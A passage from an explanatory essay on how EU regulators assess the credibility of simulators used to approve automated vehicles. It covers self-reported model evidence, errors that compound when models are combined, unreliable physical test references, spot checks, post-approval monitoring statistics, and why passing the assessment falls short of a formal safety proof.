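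Euro NCAP rates the safety of cars to help people choose one, but it has no power to approve them. A simulation it accepts for a rating therefore doesn't replace the EU's credibility assessment. Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) sets out physical tests of emergency braking for pedestrians, with annexes on the size of the obstructions and on testing in poor light. Repeatable tests like these would be a good source of real runs for validating a simulator, as long as the simulator is intended for similar situations.

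### Self-reported evidence and combined models

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, co-written by engineers from Renault and Stellantis, makes the most direct criticism. It compares the EU's rules with four other frameworks for assessing simulators and finds that all five rely largely on what developers report about their own models, with few ways for anyone else to verify it. The US mobile coverage maps showed how optimistic such reports can be when companies choose their own settings.

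The problem is worse when a model comes from a supplier. Suppliers often deliver models as compiled files, which the manufacturer can run but not inspect. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to explain why it trusts such outside inputs. An amendment by the European Commission (2026) also requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers so that safety management covers the suppliers' work. This should improve the documentation, but it doesn't give the manufacturer or the authority access to the code.

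*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* also argues that the frameworks assess models individually, although errors that are acceptable in each model can become unacceptable when engineers connect the models. In the car park example, the sensor and brake models would both have passed if the manufacturer had allowed each to shift the stopping point by up to 0.3 metres, but their combined error would have been 0.45 metres.

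This criticism is only partly fair to the EU regulation, which requires manufacturers to trace uncertainties through the whole chain of models and lets them validate the integrated system. But they can choose "one or more" of four kinds of validation, which also include validating separate models and validating the vehicle without its sensors. A manufacturer might therefore validate each model separately and never compare the complete simulator with a real car. The authority could object, but the regulation doesn't clearly require it to.

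ISO is preparing a standard for assessing the complete virtual test environment. It doesn't cover validating individual sensor or vehicle models, so manufacturers would still need to check those separately.

The physical tests can be wrong too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at a German test site with artificial rain. When operators set the equipment to 50 mm of rain per hour, only about 31 mm fell. If an engineer calibrated a simulator to the nominal setting, its simulated sensors would perform too well in heavy rain. Ciuffo and colleagues even allow a more detailed simulator to replace a physical test as the reference.

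Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that the UN framework calls for manufacturers to cover the conditions in which their system will operate but doesn't supply methods for doing so, and that the number of possible scenarios is practically infinite. They propose linking Europe's separate scenario databases so that manufacturers can search them together. A larger collection would reduce the chance of overlooking a known danger, but it would not contain reactions that automated cars have not yet caused.

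### The case for checks from several directions

Regulators can reply that approval never depends on the simulator alone. If the simulated sensor performs better than the real one, the real car may brake late on the track. Road tests may also reveal that the simulated drivers were more polite than real ones. Ciuffo and colleagues argue for looking beyond validation because it covers a limited range and real data are hard to get. An audit can find problems that no comparison of test results would show, such as a team that doesn't know the limits of its simulator.

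A fixed tolerance might also make matters worse by giving manufacturers a reason to tune their simulators to the official comparison tests, just as engineers can make a radio simulator match a drive test for the wrong reasons. Spot checks make such tuning harder because manufacturers can't be sure which scenarios the authority will choose. They work only if authorities carry out physical checks and employ people who can recognise a weak argument.

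Monitoring after approval covers problems that everyone missed beforehand. EU manufacturers must report a serious collision without delay and show each year that their vehicles perform consistently with the pre-sale assessment. If simulation predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 hours and the fleet makes five, engineers will find out within weeks.

Monitoring takes much longer to show that deaths are rare enough. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles for ten hours a day, or 3.65 million hours a year. It would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below one per 10 million hours. That would take more than eight years, during which the company would have replaced the software many times.

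Warning signs are quicker to collect. A Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested two such measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Crashes are so rare that most of the measure's alarms would be false, but a rising number of alarms could show that the simulated traffic had been too easy.

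### Trusted for tests or for a proof

A simulator that passes the EU's assessment is trusted for a defined set of tests. Under the regulation, the outcome explicitly sets the "envelope" within which the manufacturer can use it. In effect, the simulator is accredited for a stated use, which is a reasonable basis for approval as long as the authority checks some results with physical tests and the other pillars work.

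The assessment is not enough for a formal proof. The (1−e)^n bound has to cover every state and action, but the assessment measures only chosen metrics in chosen scenarios, usually with one version of the driving software. It also does not require the manufacturer to estimate e.

The car park example comes closer to a proof than most because it has an explicit margin of 0.45 metres. If the simulator's error could never exceed that margin within the stated limits, a proof that the simulated car always stops at least 0.45 metres short would also prove that the real car always stops short. But the margin comes from 60 paired tests, so by the calculation used earlier for 300 runs, the error could still exceed the largest one measured in about 5% of similar runs.

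The manufacturer could reduce that figure with more tests or, for the brakes, replace it with a physical limit. It has no such limit for how late the sensors might detect a person in dark clothes between two parked vans.
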